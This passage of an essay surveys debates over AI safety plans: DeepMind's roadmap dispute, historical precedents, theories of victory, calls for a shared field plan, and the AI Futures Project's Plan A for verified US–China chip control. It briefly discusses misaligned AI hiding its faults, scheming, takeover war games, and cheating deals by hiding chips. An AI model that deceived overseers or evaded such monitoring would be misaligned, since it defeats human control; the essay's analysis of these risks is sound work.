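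One reply extended the comparison to thousands of new employees who think fifty times faster than everyone else, some of whom join the department that does the hiring. If that department made one bad choice early on, the people it chose could fill the organisation with others like themselves. Shah answered that human employees also mislead and flatter their managers, and that companies get by with imperfect remedies. He expected better remedies for AI because developers have far more ways to inspect and control it. But he agreed that little could be learned about scheming from the evidence so far, since the models were still not very capable.

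The critic then asked Shah whether he had a plan for misaligned superintelligence. Shah said that if he had one, it was to keep forecasting abilities and risks some way ahead, work out how to deal with them, and repeat. He thought the two lines of defence, especially the alignment work, might extend to superintelligence, but he expected surprises. He accepted that safety methods must at some point transfer from AIs too weak to take over to AIs strong enough to do so, but he thought this step was much smaller than the one from Gemini 3 to superintelligence.

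The critic considered this an extremely vague roadmap. The critic expected any large, complex and important project to have a sketch of the route, with details to follow, and asked whether Shah's experience was different. Shah said it was, and that he would expect a roadmap for a moderate project needing up to about ten person-years of research, but not for a large and complex one. He added that making a roadmap was not the standard advice for startups either, although they also have to do something new.

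His comparison with startups is weaker than it looks, because nobody can spread the risk of a misaligned superintelligence the way investors spread the risk of a startup failing. Karnofsky gave starting a company as his example of something that does need a plan. Both can be right, since founders need to know what they are trying to build but often change their product when customers don't want it. They can risk this because a failed startup mostly hurts its owners and staff, and investors can back dozens of companies and expect most to fail.

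The critic accepted that there might be good arguments for having no roadmap, but thought Google DeepMind should then say loudly, inside and outside the company, that it had none for misaligned superintelligence. Hobbhahn had similarly asked labs to tell their own decision-makers if a plan was still undeveloped. The critic also offered at least ten-to-one odds that, if they picked three of the largest research programmes, such as Apollo and the Manhattan Project, all three would have had a high-level roadmap quite early. The critic used "roadmap" to mean a list of the core technical problems and some plausible solutions to try, even if people later discarded all of them.

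Shah replied that his team's paper easily met this standard, but he thought the standard had almost nothing to do with what people in AI safety usually mean by a plan. He was frustrated that people outside the company dismissed the paper without reading it, and the critic had relied on an AI's summary. The critic still wanted to know where the paper explained how its methods would cope with superintelligence. Shah pointed to the section on misalignment, but doubted it would change the critic's mind, because his team had not written it for that reader.

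In another comment, Shah said that people who claimed Google DeepMind had no plan were being misleading, but were not wrong. He hardly ever called the paper a plan himself, because he thought the safety community had given the word a new meaning that made it useless. He argued that nobody outside that community expects a plan to include an estimate of how likely it is to fail. He guessed, without checking, that the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, had no long discussion of what would happen if the United Nations became deadlocked. But Bernard Baruch did foresee that problem when he presented the plan, and he insisted that no country should be able to use its veto to escape punishment for breaking the agreement. The Soviet Union objected to this, and the plan failed.

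### Apollo, Manhattan and the bet

The critic would probably have won the argument about both projects they named. In February 1961, a NASA committee under George Low reported that a Moon landing was feasible. It had considered flying straight to the Moon on a giant rocket, or using several smaller rockets to carry up a ship in pieces for astronauts to join in Earth orbit. President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to a landing on 25 May 1961. On 11 July 1962, more than thirteen months later, NASA announced that it had chosen a different method, in which the main ship would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander went down and came back. So NASA had a roadmap in the critic's sense before it had Kennedy's deadline, but it discarded both of the main solutions.

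NASA had also started building by then. In November 1961 it had picked the company that would make the main spacecraft, before it knew that the craft would have to dock with a lander. The first version couldn't dock, so engineers had to design a second one. Shah could still fairly say that NASA made real progress without knowing its route.

The Manhattan Project also had candidate methods early, but in 1942 nobody knew which would produce enough material for a bomb, so its leaders pursued several at once. They dropped centrifuges that year but built huge plants for two other ways of enriching uranium, and added a third in 1944. Meanwhile, reactors were producing plutonium. The enrichment methods turned out to work best in combination, with the output of one plant feeding another.

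The scientists at Los Alamos had hoped to use a gun-type design for plutonium as well as for uranium. In the summer of 1944, measurements showed that plutonium made in reactors would start to react too soon for a gun to work. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, gave up the plutonium gun in July and reorganised the laboratory around implosion, which a small group there had been studying since 1943. The laboratory tested an implosion bomb a year later. A detailed plan from 1943 would have been wrong about one of the project's most important parts, but the project recovered quickly because people there were already working on an alternative.

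Both sides can use this history. Shah can point out that neither project could have followed a detailed plan from the start, and that the most important lessons in both came from doing the work. If a roadmap is only a list of problems and candidate solutions, his company has one. But NASA's early options, including those it rejected, were all plans for reaching the Moon, while Google DeepMind's paper is about AGI and leaves some of the risks of superintelligence for later. Shah thinks its methods may be enough for misalignment beyond AGI, and the critic does not. Winning the bet would not have settled this disagreement, which depends on whether the methods work.

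The critic also chose two famous successes, so the bet could not show that roadmaps cause success. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project began in 1982 with a ten-year programme but fell far short of its AI goals.

The two projects could also survive most of their mistakes. A fire killed three Apollo astronauts on the ground in 1967, and NASA redesigned the spacecraft and reached the Moon two and a half years later. Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried about one mistake that nobody could have corrected: a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated before the first test that this would not happen. Yudkowsky argues that superintelligence is a danger of this kind, but AI researchers have no theory that would let them do a similar calculation.

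The Manhattan Project is a good precedent for a portfolio of approaches, but a poor one for distributed effort. General Leslie Groves controlled the money for all the enrichment plants and could decide how to combine them, and Oppenheimer could move much of his laboratory to a new problem within weeks. A lab's leaders have this kind of control over their own staff, but nobody has it over the AI safety field.

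## 2024–2026: Should the whole field share one plan?

Nobody is in charge of the AI safety field, so its members could only share a plan by agreeing to one. In 2024 two groups argued that people should at least decide what success would look like. A year later Brandon Riggs, a newcomer to the field, proposed one central plan for everyone in it.

### Two proposals from 2024

Katzke and Bullock (2024), writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, complained in *AI governance needs a theory of victory* that people who work on AI policy mostly describe disasters to avoid. They thought aiming for one good outcome might be easier, just as new chess players often do better by learning a standard opening than by memorising every trap.

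A theory of victory, as they use the term, is a final outcome plus a believable account of how to reach it. The outcome must make the risk negligible for a very long time and leave people free to decide later what they want from AI. The account must include actions someone can take, so hoping for a lucky technical barrier doesn't count.

They discussed three candidate plans. Countries could agree on a moratorium, which would stop AI development beyond some threshold indefinitely. An "AI leviathan", meaning a single well-controlled AI or an agency equipped with one, could prevent anyone else from building dangerous systems. Under "defensive acceleration", governments would pay for protective technology, such as better cybersecurity, so that defence stays ahead of attack. Each has a serious difficulty. A moratorium needs more global cooperation than countries have ever managed, a leviathan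 could make its builders' mistakes permanent, and defensive acceleration depends on knowing which technologies will favour defenders, which people can't always tell beforehand.

Katzke and Bullock didn't choose between the theories. They asked organisations to say openly which one they were following, because groups that want different outcomes may undo each other's work. One commenter who preferred the leviathan, for example, thought many steps towards defensive acceleration were counterproductive to that goal and wanted to persuade people to drop them.

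Katzke and Bullock's main precedent was nuclear weapons. Niels Bohr tried to get the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate before an arms race began, and Bertrand Russell proposed that the Americans use their temporary monopoly to force everyone else to disarm. Neither idea succeeded, and the nuclear powers came to rely on deterrence. Deterrence falls short of Katzke and Bullock's standard because it works only while the leaders of nuclear powers behave rationally. Yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a defender of distributed effort could say that the world has lasted eighty years without a theory of victory. Katzke and Bullock would answer that if the risk of a disaster never becomes negligible, the disaster will almost certainly happen eventually. That is correct over a long enough period, but it doesn't show how soon anyone needs a theory of victory.

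In October 2024, ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, published *A Narrow Path*, which sets out three phases. In the first, countries pass laws that prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, including bans on AI that improves AI. In the second, they set up international institutions to keep rivalry or a rogue developer from wrecking the arrangement. In the third, people build much more powerful AI, but only once they have the science to keep it under control. This is a plan in the strict sense, and unlike any lab's plan, it covers everyone who might build superintelligence.

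The weak point of ControlAI's plan is enforcement. One reader objected that researchers could still find ways to build powerful AI with fewer chips, even if large data centres were inspected. Riggs later cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power needed falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years and two in ten, when ControlAI's first phase would be only half over. The trend may not last, and a ban on some AI research would probably slow it. A reader of *AI governance needs a theory of victory* guessed that controlling data centres alone might work for 10 or 20 years, but that a permanent moratorium would eventually have to cover laptops and phones.

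### Thirty conversations

Riggs worked on business strategy before he came to AI safety. At an effective altruism conference in 2024, he asked about 30 people who worked on AI what the overall plan was. They didn't agree on one, and many didn't think of their own work as part of a plan. He got similar answers over the following months, including at a London centre for safety researchers. In 2025 he argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the field should write a plan, keep it in one prominent place and update it as people found better ideas.

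Riggs's informal sample of 30 people is enough to suggest that the field has no agreed plan that everyone in it can easily find. If he had picked them at random, and one in ten people in the field knew of such a plan, the chance that none of the 30 knew of it would be only about 4 per cent. He did not pick at random, and people at an effective altruism conference may differ from those who work in companies or governments. But if a plan were that easy to find, at least one of 30 people working in the field would probably have been able to name it.

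The conversations can't show that the field needs such a plan, or that people without one fail to coordinate in other ways. Riggs also didn't report what each person said. *Big Picture AI Safety* is better evidence on that point because all the interviewees got the same questions. In one, they had to imagine that the safety field had prevented a catastrophe and say what it had done. This is close to asking for a theory of victory, and an interviewer could compare the answers.

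*Introducing International AI Governance Alliance (IAIGA)* reports that the proposed alliance's founders talked to 30 organisations and also found no consensus on what to do, though the organisations leaned towards international action and thought it would be much easier after an AI disaster. Like Riggs, the founders had their own proposal to fill the gap.

Many AI safety plans exist. A writer at BlueDot Impact (2025), which runs courses on AI safety, read more than 50 of them and interviewed over ten researchers for an overview of the main approaches. Riggs complained that people had not united behind any plan. He thought *A Narrow Path* was among the best he had found, and would have been happy to make it the field's first shared plan.

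### If your project succeeded, would AI be safe?

Riggs proposed testing whether a plan is complete by asking whether AI would be safe if the whole plan worked. He applied this test to several kinds of current work. Suppose a university group found a training method that completely solved alignment. To use it, OpenAI might have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars rebuilding its systems and retraining its models. Google might have to spend two or three years researching the new approach when it could carry on with what it had already built. Even if both companies switched, every other developer could keep using the old methods.

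AI would still not be safe if diplomats persuaded the United States and China to stop racing. Somebody would have to check that both were keeping their word, and a third country or a small private group might build superintelligence anyway.

Almost no single project could pass this test, but that needn't be a fault. A lock is worth fitting even though it doesn't protect a house from fire. The test is more useful when applied to the whole field, because people can then imagine that every current project succeeds and look for what is missing. Riggs thought the missing part was the deployment problem. He suggested perhaps 5 per cent of the field worked on it when a third should, though he admitted making up both numbers.

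The forum post *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* supports part of this diagnosis. It argues that most good safety practices are basic ideas known from the start, but that competitive pressure keeps companies from adopting them, so someone has to enforce them. But ControlAI had already made enforcement central to its plan, and Katzke and Bullock had discussed it for all three of their theories. Riggs had better grounds for saying that technical researchers and policy people were not coordinating their work.

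The test also requires people to agree on what "safe" means. Riggs suggested a 1 in 14 million chance of extinction from AI per century, taken from the odds of a fatal crash on a single flight. Katzke and Bullock asked that the expected time before an AI catastrophe be several hundreds or thousands of years. If it were 1,000 years and the risk stayed constant, the chance of a catastrophe in any one century would be almost 10 per cent, more than a million times Riggs's figure. Riggs said his number was only a starting point, but under these two proposals for a common goal, the work would be finished at very different levels of risk.

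### Why publish a plan with holes in it?

Riggs drafted a plan to show what he meant. The field would solve four problems (misaligned AI, misuse, runaway superintelligence and accidents) and then find a way to enforce the solutions worldwide. He said he had thrown the plan together, and he listed several reasons it might fail. He wanted readers to judge the idea of a shared plan separately from his draft.

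His main argument was that people are more likely to help fix a plan's flaws if the plan is public. If everyone can see that the best available plan has no way to detect secret training runs, researchers know what to work on and funders know what to pay for. A public plan also shows people which work is unnecessary. He imagined a craftsman who spends months carving a door for a community centre, only to find that the builders are putting up a pavilion without walls. Newcomers would benefit most, because they have no easy way to learn what the field's leaders have in mind.

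Rob Bensinger had made a similar case to the labs in 2022, but he was mainly concerned with mistakes inside each lab's plan. Riggs wanted to use a plan to divide work among people with no common employer. He also asked critics to offer something better if they could, with the flawed plan staying in place until they did.

The little evidence on whether people will fix the flaws in a published plan isn't encouraging. A website called AI-Plans already let people post plans for others to vote on and criticise. One reader found only one plan there with a score above zero, and took this as support for Riggs because it suggested that people in the field were good at criticism but rarely offered replacements. It may also mean that people who publish weak plans mostly get criticism. One website can't settle this, since its design may have been the problem.

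Keeping a flawed plan until a better one appears also makes sense only if following it does no harm. A plan with gaps may be worth keeping, but a plan that increases the danger isn't worth following even if nobody has a replacement.

### Objections and replies

Riggs listed objections to his own proposal and answered most of them.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Choosing a plan early may exclude the unlikely idea that would have worked. | If people agree on this, the plan can be to try many things, perhaps for two years, and then concentrate on what has gone best. |
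| If the shared plan is wrong, the whole field fails together. | The plan can reserve people and money for alternatives. |
| Consensus may be impossible, or too hard to maintain. | Specialists can debate each part on a forum and vote until one idea clearly wins. |
| Opponents could study a public plan and work around it. | The field can publish its aims and the jobs it needs to fill, but keep sensitive details private. |

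He had no answer to the objection that researchers can't easily change subject, since they depend on their existing skills and grants.

Riggs thought the difficulty of reaching consensus was one of the most serious problems, and forum votes would do little to solve it. Voters give up nothing by voting, and no lab or foundation would have to act on the result. People also disagree partly because they worry about different dangers. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues looked at strategies for three: a takeover by misaligned AI, wars over AI, and a small group using AI to gain power. Someone who fears the last of these most has good reason to oppose a leviathan, even if it might deal well with the other two.

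ControlAI's later work shows how a field could exclude a useful idea by settling on one plan too early. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, describes the group's campaign to brief politicians directly about extinction and superintelligence. He thinks most politicians had never heard about these risks, but most policy organisations act as if politicians needed persuading, and so worry about seeming respectable. Some experts had advised ControlAI to talk about current issues instead. Alfour reports that in little more than a year, ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign.

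If those experts had written the field's shared plan, they might have left this campaign out. But the figures are ControlAI's own, and it is much easier for lawmakers to back a campaign than to pass a binding law. ControlAI also had its own plan with clear steps, so its success is evidence both for planning within an organisation and for leaving organisations free to disagree.

### Can "try many things" be the plan?

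Riggs conceded a good deal in his reply about early commitment. Defenders of distributed effort don't object to writing down that the field should try many things. Such a document would be a portfolio rather than a plan. It would also fail his own test, because even if a broad search found a perfect alignment method, the field would still need to get every developer to use it.

He still thought it important that somebody keep track of the search. If volunteers looking for a lost hiker choose their own routes, they may all walk the same easy trail. A coordinator with a map doesn't know where the hiker is either, but can tell them that nobody has checked the ravine and that it is time to give up on the trail. This helps even if the volunteers are free to ignore the advice. The comparison makes AI safety look easier than it is, because a search party knows when it has found the hiker, while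 safety researchers may not agree that a method has worked.

Michael Dickens, the critic who wanted labs to call their plans a last resort, makes a more exact proposal in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (2026). He objects to plans in which every step depends on a different assumption, because one false assumption ruins the whole plan. He counts at least eight such assumptions in Google DeepMind's 2025 approach, including that progress will be smooth and that an AI can solve alignment without itself being an existential threat. He credits the company with some variety because it has a second line of defence.

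Dickens wants plans with several routes, each able to succeed even if the assumptions behind the others are false. He wants companies to say what they will do if their main route fails, and governments to require them to prepare for a list of possible futures. His best example is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, which describes four futures and what a good outcome would require in each. BlueDot Impact's *What makes a good AI safety plan?* sets a similar standard, that a plan should have backups in case important assumptions prove wrong.

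A plan like this would address the fear that the whole field will fail together better than a promise to reserve some money for alternatives would. It would also differ from distributed effort, because somebody would have to check that the routes depend on different things. People who choose their own projects can all end up relying on the same assumption without noticing, as Nate Soares thought most alignment researchers had by 2022.

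### A movement without a platform

Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics at the research firm Bismarck Analysis, criticised the field from outside in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025). He wrote that people who fear extinction from AI had no developed policy platform. Some wanted laws requiring models to pass safety tests, but others thought such tests would create false confidence. Some wanted export controls to keep the West ahead of China, while others wanted a treaty with China. He wrote that they were united mostly by a feeling that "Something Must Be Done".

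Landau-Taylor argued that a movement with no party line or means of enforcing one is easy for others to exploit. Political groups had taken over the name "AI safety" for other causes, and AI companies had taken the movement's researchers and money. DeepMind's first investor met its founder at an event run by the organisation that became MIRI. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever helped found OpenAI within months of signing an open letter on AI safety. He concluded that the people most worried about AI had done more than anyone to speed it up.

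These connections show that safety advocates helped the labs get started, but they don't show how much later others would have done the same work without them. *What just happened?*, an essay on the history of alignment research, also holds that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI's abilities. But it says the alignment community had a plan, which was to advance alignment faster than those abilities. If so, people following a widely shared plan did some of the damage, and more unity might have made it worse.

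Landau-Taylor found that most of the movement agreed on one policy, slowing AI down to buy time. He thought it would backfire because American institutions were getting worse and a government convinced of AI's power would develop it for the military. He also saw no good reason to think that superintelligence was near. That position has become much harder to defend since January 2025.

In the LessWrong discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a reader replied that most people want extra time for alignment research, which accumulates even while governments get worse. Readers who agreed on buying time still disagreed about how much would be enough, and one doubted that even 100 years would be. Another was fairly hopeful about a century, and pointed out that the field had probably received less money in twenty years than the physics laboratory CERN spends in one,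 about €1.2 billion.

Landau-Taylor singled out one plan as logically sound, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to halt AI until scientists can create much more intelligent people to do the research. He considered its assumptions absurd but accepted that the plan would help if they all held. This shows a weakness in the completeness test, because anyone can write a complete plan by assuming that very difficult steps succeed. Riggs admitted that his own draft involved a lot of "magic wand waving". Katzke and Bullock avoided this problem by also requiring a strategy to be plausible.

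Nora Ammann, who worked on AI safety at ARIA, a British government research agency, thought the essay was very poor. Ammann objected to treating such a varied group as one movement, and doubted that a single safety plan was possible or desirable. Ammann argued that as more people notice what AI can do, they will naturally respond in ways that don't entirely fit together, and that the problem is complex and uncertain enough that uniting behind one plan might be a mistake.

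Ammann is surely right that no document could organise everyone who is starting to react to AI. The argument is less convincing against a plan for people who already work on safety full time, particularly if the plan includes several routes. Ammann allowed that somewhat more coherence might be good. A public record of who is working on what, and which possibilities nobody is covering, would provide some coherence without anyone having to follow a leader.

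### A field that disagrees about the goal

Max Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, from October 2025, points to a harder obstacle to a shared plan. Tegmark describes one camp that considers superintelligence inevitable, perhaps because of capitalism or China, and wants its own company or country to build it first and safely. The other camp thinks nobody should race to build it, because it might be impossible to control or might lead to tyranny or extinction. Someone who reposted the piece on the Effective Altruism Forum believed that most of that movement's money and influence was in the racing camp.

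One commenter thought it was fair to point out a major disagreement but wrong to ask readers to pick a side, because people should avoid making a belief part of their identity. Another thought people were confused by a complex subject and any of them might still change their minds. If they are merely confused, enough discussion might bring them to agree on a shared plan. But one participant in the debate over *Plan 1 and Plan 2* had taken people carefully through the whole case for thinking alignment is hard, and some understood every step and still didn't believe all of it.

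*Plan 1 and Plan 2* treats the split as a division of labour. People working on Plan 1 try to get an international agreement to stop the race, so that humanity can build aligned superintelligence later under better conditions. People working on Plan 2 try to make things go well even if the race continues. Each group can hope that the other succeeds. The post says, without giving figures, that Plan 2 gets far more money, and concludes that an extra donation may do more good in Plan 1 even if the donor has more faith in Plan 2.

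It also asks people who consider an agreement unrealistic to say publicly that one would be good. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports rough estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, of how much an agreement might help. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent if the world carries on roughly as now, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. Under a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown, the risk falls to about 7 per cent. Someone who accepted these estimates could spend a career on Plan 2 and still badly want Plan 1 to work.

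In principle, the two plans are compatible. Riggs drew a version of his plan in which a campaign to pause AI gives everything else more time. The plans conflict when people must decide how to treat a particular company or country. A supporter of Plan 2 may want a careful lab to have the best models, while a supporter of Plan 1 sees that lab as part of the race. Export controls might help a safer country keep its lead but make an agreement with China harder to reach. One commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* saw a direct trade-off, because someone who is optimistic about alignment and isn't trying to stop the race has a reason to go faster.

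Katzke and Bullock suggested that people who can't choose a theory of victory should prefer measures that help under several of them, such as making the public more aware of the risk. Both of Tegmark's camps could support that without sharing a plan. But Landau-Taylor blames raising awareness for inspiring the founders of the labs.

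## 2026: A detailed plan, and a case for steps that suit many views

In July 2026 Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that it was "increasingly clear that nobody has a plan" in case AI turned out to be as important as its developers say. He was introducing *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which is led by Daniel Kokotajlo. Their previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended with superintelligent AI either killing everyone or leaving a few people permanently in charge. Plan A describes what they would like to happen instead, year by year until 2040, with more than a dozen supplements on the details.

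Alexander argues that governments can't sensibly regulate AI, or even react to it, unless they know what they are aiming for. Katzke and Bullock had said much the same in 2024, but they only sketched their three theories of victory. Plan A has dates, quantities and an account of who must agree to what. It is not quite a plan in the strict sense, because its authors don't claim that the steps would be enough. Kokotajlo puts the chance of a total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if the world follows the plan, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded that month.

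### From a deal to a handover

The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, describes a scenario in which American leaders make only good decisions, while everyone else pursues their own interests and cheats when it pays. Without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. AI becomes the main issue in the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the United States and China agree to regulate it jointly. China has similar fears about losing control of AI and is also losing the race. Since neither government trusts the other, the deal has to be worth keeping even for a country that expects its rival to cheat.

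The two countries first work out where the chips are. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow new ones from the factory. Most existing chips are in data centres that are too large and use too much electricity to hide, and inspectors can use sales records to find many of the others. The authors estimate that this would find 98.5 per cent of them. All the chips then go to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can check what the other is running. Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

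Someone trying to cheat might link up ordinary computers instead of using these chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander replies that the largest training run yet spread across many places reached about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model, and even that used specialised chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model this way would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the world's phones and computers, and no government could arrange that in secret.

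AI development stops for about six months in 2029 while the inspectors set up. Companies then resume training under a ceiling on how capable their models may be, and the two countries raise it together. The companies have to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, though customers' conversations stay private. Kokotajlo expects this "total research transparency" to speed up safety research, expose hidden biases in models and help other companies catch up, so that nobody gets a monopoly.

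In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops rising at about the level of the best human experts. Companies keep these AIs in guarded data centres and put vast numbers of them to work on alignment, starting with their own. Alexander describes about ten years of this, although the scenario's dates allow for closer to five. If the problem is still unsolved, the pause continues.

Around 2040 in the story, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, people give the AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while human governments keep making policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Alexander adds that if the AIs say they need until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, people should give them that time.

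The plan also covers what happens if the deal collapses. By then companies would have far more computing power than in 2029, so a new race would go faster than the old one. The plan therefore calls for each side to be able to disable data centres the other has built since the deal. It suggests putting some American ones in Mongolia and some Chinese ones in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war.

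### Why not stop for longer?

The plan aims for superintelligence by 2040 rather than 2100 mainly because, Alexander argues, the deal would eventually collapse. He points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, but his other example, the START treaties between Washington and Moscow, held for decades. These cases show that agreements end, but we can't infer from them whether to expect this one to last five years or thirty.

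He also worries about the chips that inspectors miss. If a country hid 1.5 per cent of its chips, the authors calculate that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage, by which time the open projects should have finished. But chips and algorithms keep improving. At the rate Riggs cited for algorithms alone, a job that takes 5 per cent of today's phones and computers would take about 0.02 per cent of them after five years, a share that inspectors might well overlook. Plan A tries to slow such improvements but doesn't expect to stop them. Alexander's last reason, which the authors left out of the main text, is that a long delay leaves people exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help reduce.

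The authors also wrote short scenarios for four other courses a president might take. Kokotajlo described them to 80,000 Hours.

| Plan | What the United States does | What worries the authors |
|---|---|---|
| A | Makes a verified deal with China and slows down for about a decade | Regulators approve a dangerous system, or the deal breaks down |
| B | Slows down and tries to hold China back, perhaps by sabotage | The conflict escalates |
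| C | Uses up its lead over China on safety | A few months is too little time |
| D | Races as fast as it can | AIs that nobody can control end up running research and weapons |
| S | Joins an international agreement to shut down development | The agreement fails and the race resumes at full speed |

Kokotajlo thinks the few months in Plan C are too short because a misaligned AI may hide its faults, and because developers will probably have to stop and redo their work several times on the way to superintelligence.

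Plan S is the closest rival to Plan A. The AI Futures Project said in replies to comments on its LessWrong announcement that Plan S "might even be better". One reader suggested making a shutdown harder to reverse by destroying many of the chips, the factories that make them, and the machines those factories use. Rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive the deal if it failed. One author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain a bigger advantage if everyone else had given theirs up.

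The same reader doubted that governments could do much to slow the invention of better algorithms, and gave a made-up example. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a technique that makes its model subtly smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they were worried about a floating data centre harming fish. By the time the agency works out what has happened, companies in Europe and America have copied the technique. The reader guessed that this kind of regulation would slow progress by a factor of two at most.

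It is only a story, but governments do find factories easier to control than ideas. Tom Davidson, another critic, would ban new data centres but let algorithms improve. Kokotajlo called this very reasonable but prefers his own version, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't make people forget an algorithm.

The choice between Plan A and Plan S depends largely on how long a deal would last, as Kokotajlo has said. He might switch to something like Plan S if he became convinced that deals could stay stable for decades. If even a ten-year slowdown meant simply trusting China, he would want to go faster.

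### Why recommend something unlikely?

The authors put the chance that anything like Plan A will happen at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo thinks a major deal with China is unlikely and suspects total research transparency is the least likely part.

One reason to publish it anyway is to set a minimum standard. If a politician proposes to ban data centres, or to weaken safety rules so that America can compete with China, Alexander wants voters to ask where the proposal would lead and whether the result would be as good as Plan A. Those questions are useful even to someone who dislikes the plan.

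The other reason is that governments sometimes change their minds very quickly. Alexander cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in a crisis and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, points to the pandemic, when governments adopted lockdowns and huge cash payments that would have sounded absurd in January 2020. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people in Washington know what is politically possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible in a few years. Preparation matters more here than in most crises because a president can't sign a verified deal until someone has built the equipment to verify it.

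Officials would also have to be willing to read the scenario. One reader in *AI 2040: Plan A thread*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, couldn't tell who the scenario was meant for and suspected that it was too strange to persuade politicians.

The crisis might also come too late. Kokotajlo thinks there is about an even chance that AI will have completely taken over AI research by the end of 2028, but the deal in the scenario doesn't begin until 2029. He now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same. This would start to help immediately and give China more reason to take the offer seriously. He changed his mind mainly because of feedback, and said so within about three weeks of publication. That supports Riggs's argument that a plan with holes is worth publishing, at least when the people who wrote it listen to feedback.

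### Too many things have to go right

Marius Hobbhahn, who had asked for short-timeline plans in January 2025, first felt that Plan A needed too many unlikely things to happen. He then decided he had been wrong to conclude "therefore unrealistic", because the problem was just very hard and nobody had a better plan. The authors' own odds suggest that his first reaction was accurate. His second thought is a reason to prefer Plan A to other complete plans, but it doesn't settle how much effort should go into complete plans. Tyler John, who is helping to build the verification technology, reacted as Hobbhahn did at first and still wants "more nimble plans" as well.

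Ryan Greenblatt answers that the world doesn't have to do all of it. He says a partial or lower-quality version would still help, and that verification and very strong transparency would be enough to go pretty far. Greenblatt is one of the plan's six authors, so he isn't a neutral judge. In a reply to *AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal*, an author similarly argued that transparency and the power to disable data centres would be a big improvement even if countries had to argue about everything else case by case.

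The group has tried this out in war games. About ten began with the United States and China already interested in a deal, and these went much better on average than the games that began with a race. But Kokotajlo recalls that roughly two of them went badly wrong. In the one he described in detail, the countries limited how much computing power went into AI without checking what it was used for. They made little progress on alignment, a new American administration let the companies speed up again, and misaligned AIs took over. This is weak evidence, because the players were mostly guessing how governments and AIs would behave, but it fits Greenblatt's claim, since the failed version lacked the transparency he considers essential. Kokotajlo thinks transparency is the part governments are least likely to accept, so a partial version might well leave it out.

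Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve the plan before it came out, called his critique "Selective Optimism". He thinks Plan A is an optimistic forecast, and that readers can't easily tell which parts the authors recommend and which they included to be realistic. He would have left out the dates, because people fixate on 2040 even though the details are more valuable. Mowshowitz replies that if the plan had no dates, people would have complained about that first.

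Kokotajlo accepts the main criticism and says he feels "a bit bad about this". He treats everything in the scenario as a prediction except a short list of key recommendations, but some parts are both. For example, the authors recommend sharing AI's wealth with foreigners and predict that Americans will share less than they should.

Ngo's objection is important because people can't test a plan's assumptions if they can't find them. For instance, the claim that China would agree is supposed to be a realistic prediction. Alexander expects China to welcome an "enforced tie", but Kokotajlo says the United States would keep its lead in computing power throughout. One critic Mowshowitz discusses thinks China might accept equality but would never sign a deal that kept America ahead. If that critic is right, the plan fails at the first step, even with a wise American president.

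Nate Soares of MIRI calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has ever seen, but he doubts it would work. He expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer would be to give up on building superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen. He likes Plan A because it might produce enough evidence to frighten world leaders into Plan S. His view gives a reason to start on Plan A, but also to distrust its last stage.

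### People who reject the premise

Others don't think there is anything to plan for. The journalist Timothy Lee found the scenario so implausible that he wasn't sure where to begin. He sees a gulf between people who think superintelligence implies something close to unlimited power and people like him who don't. More impressive AI might not change his mind, since he could accept that machines will outdo every expert and still deny that this would let them take over the world. Kokotajlo's best evidence is about a different question, whether progress will stall. He says critics have repeatedly named barriers that AI was about to hit, and that AI got past each one within a few years.

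Mowshowitz agrees that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A, because its downsides would be real. Readers of Astral Codex Ten likewise argued that if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, slowing it down would delay useful inventions for no reason.

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, objects to planning on this scale. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes his view that good government strategies leave plenty of options open. He thinks a step-by-step plan for something as broad as AI and the economy looks like the worst kind of central planning. He prefers to proceed by trial and error, with precautions for a few narrow risks such as engineered diseases.

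The authors answer that Plan A would give people ten more years of trial and error, while most of the alternatives allow a few months. They call it the most plausible case in which muddling through works. This is a good reply for alignment research, but it is less convincing for the deal, which leaves little room to experiment because the inspections are useless unless both countries take part.

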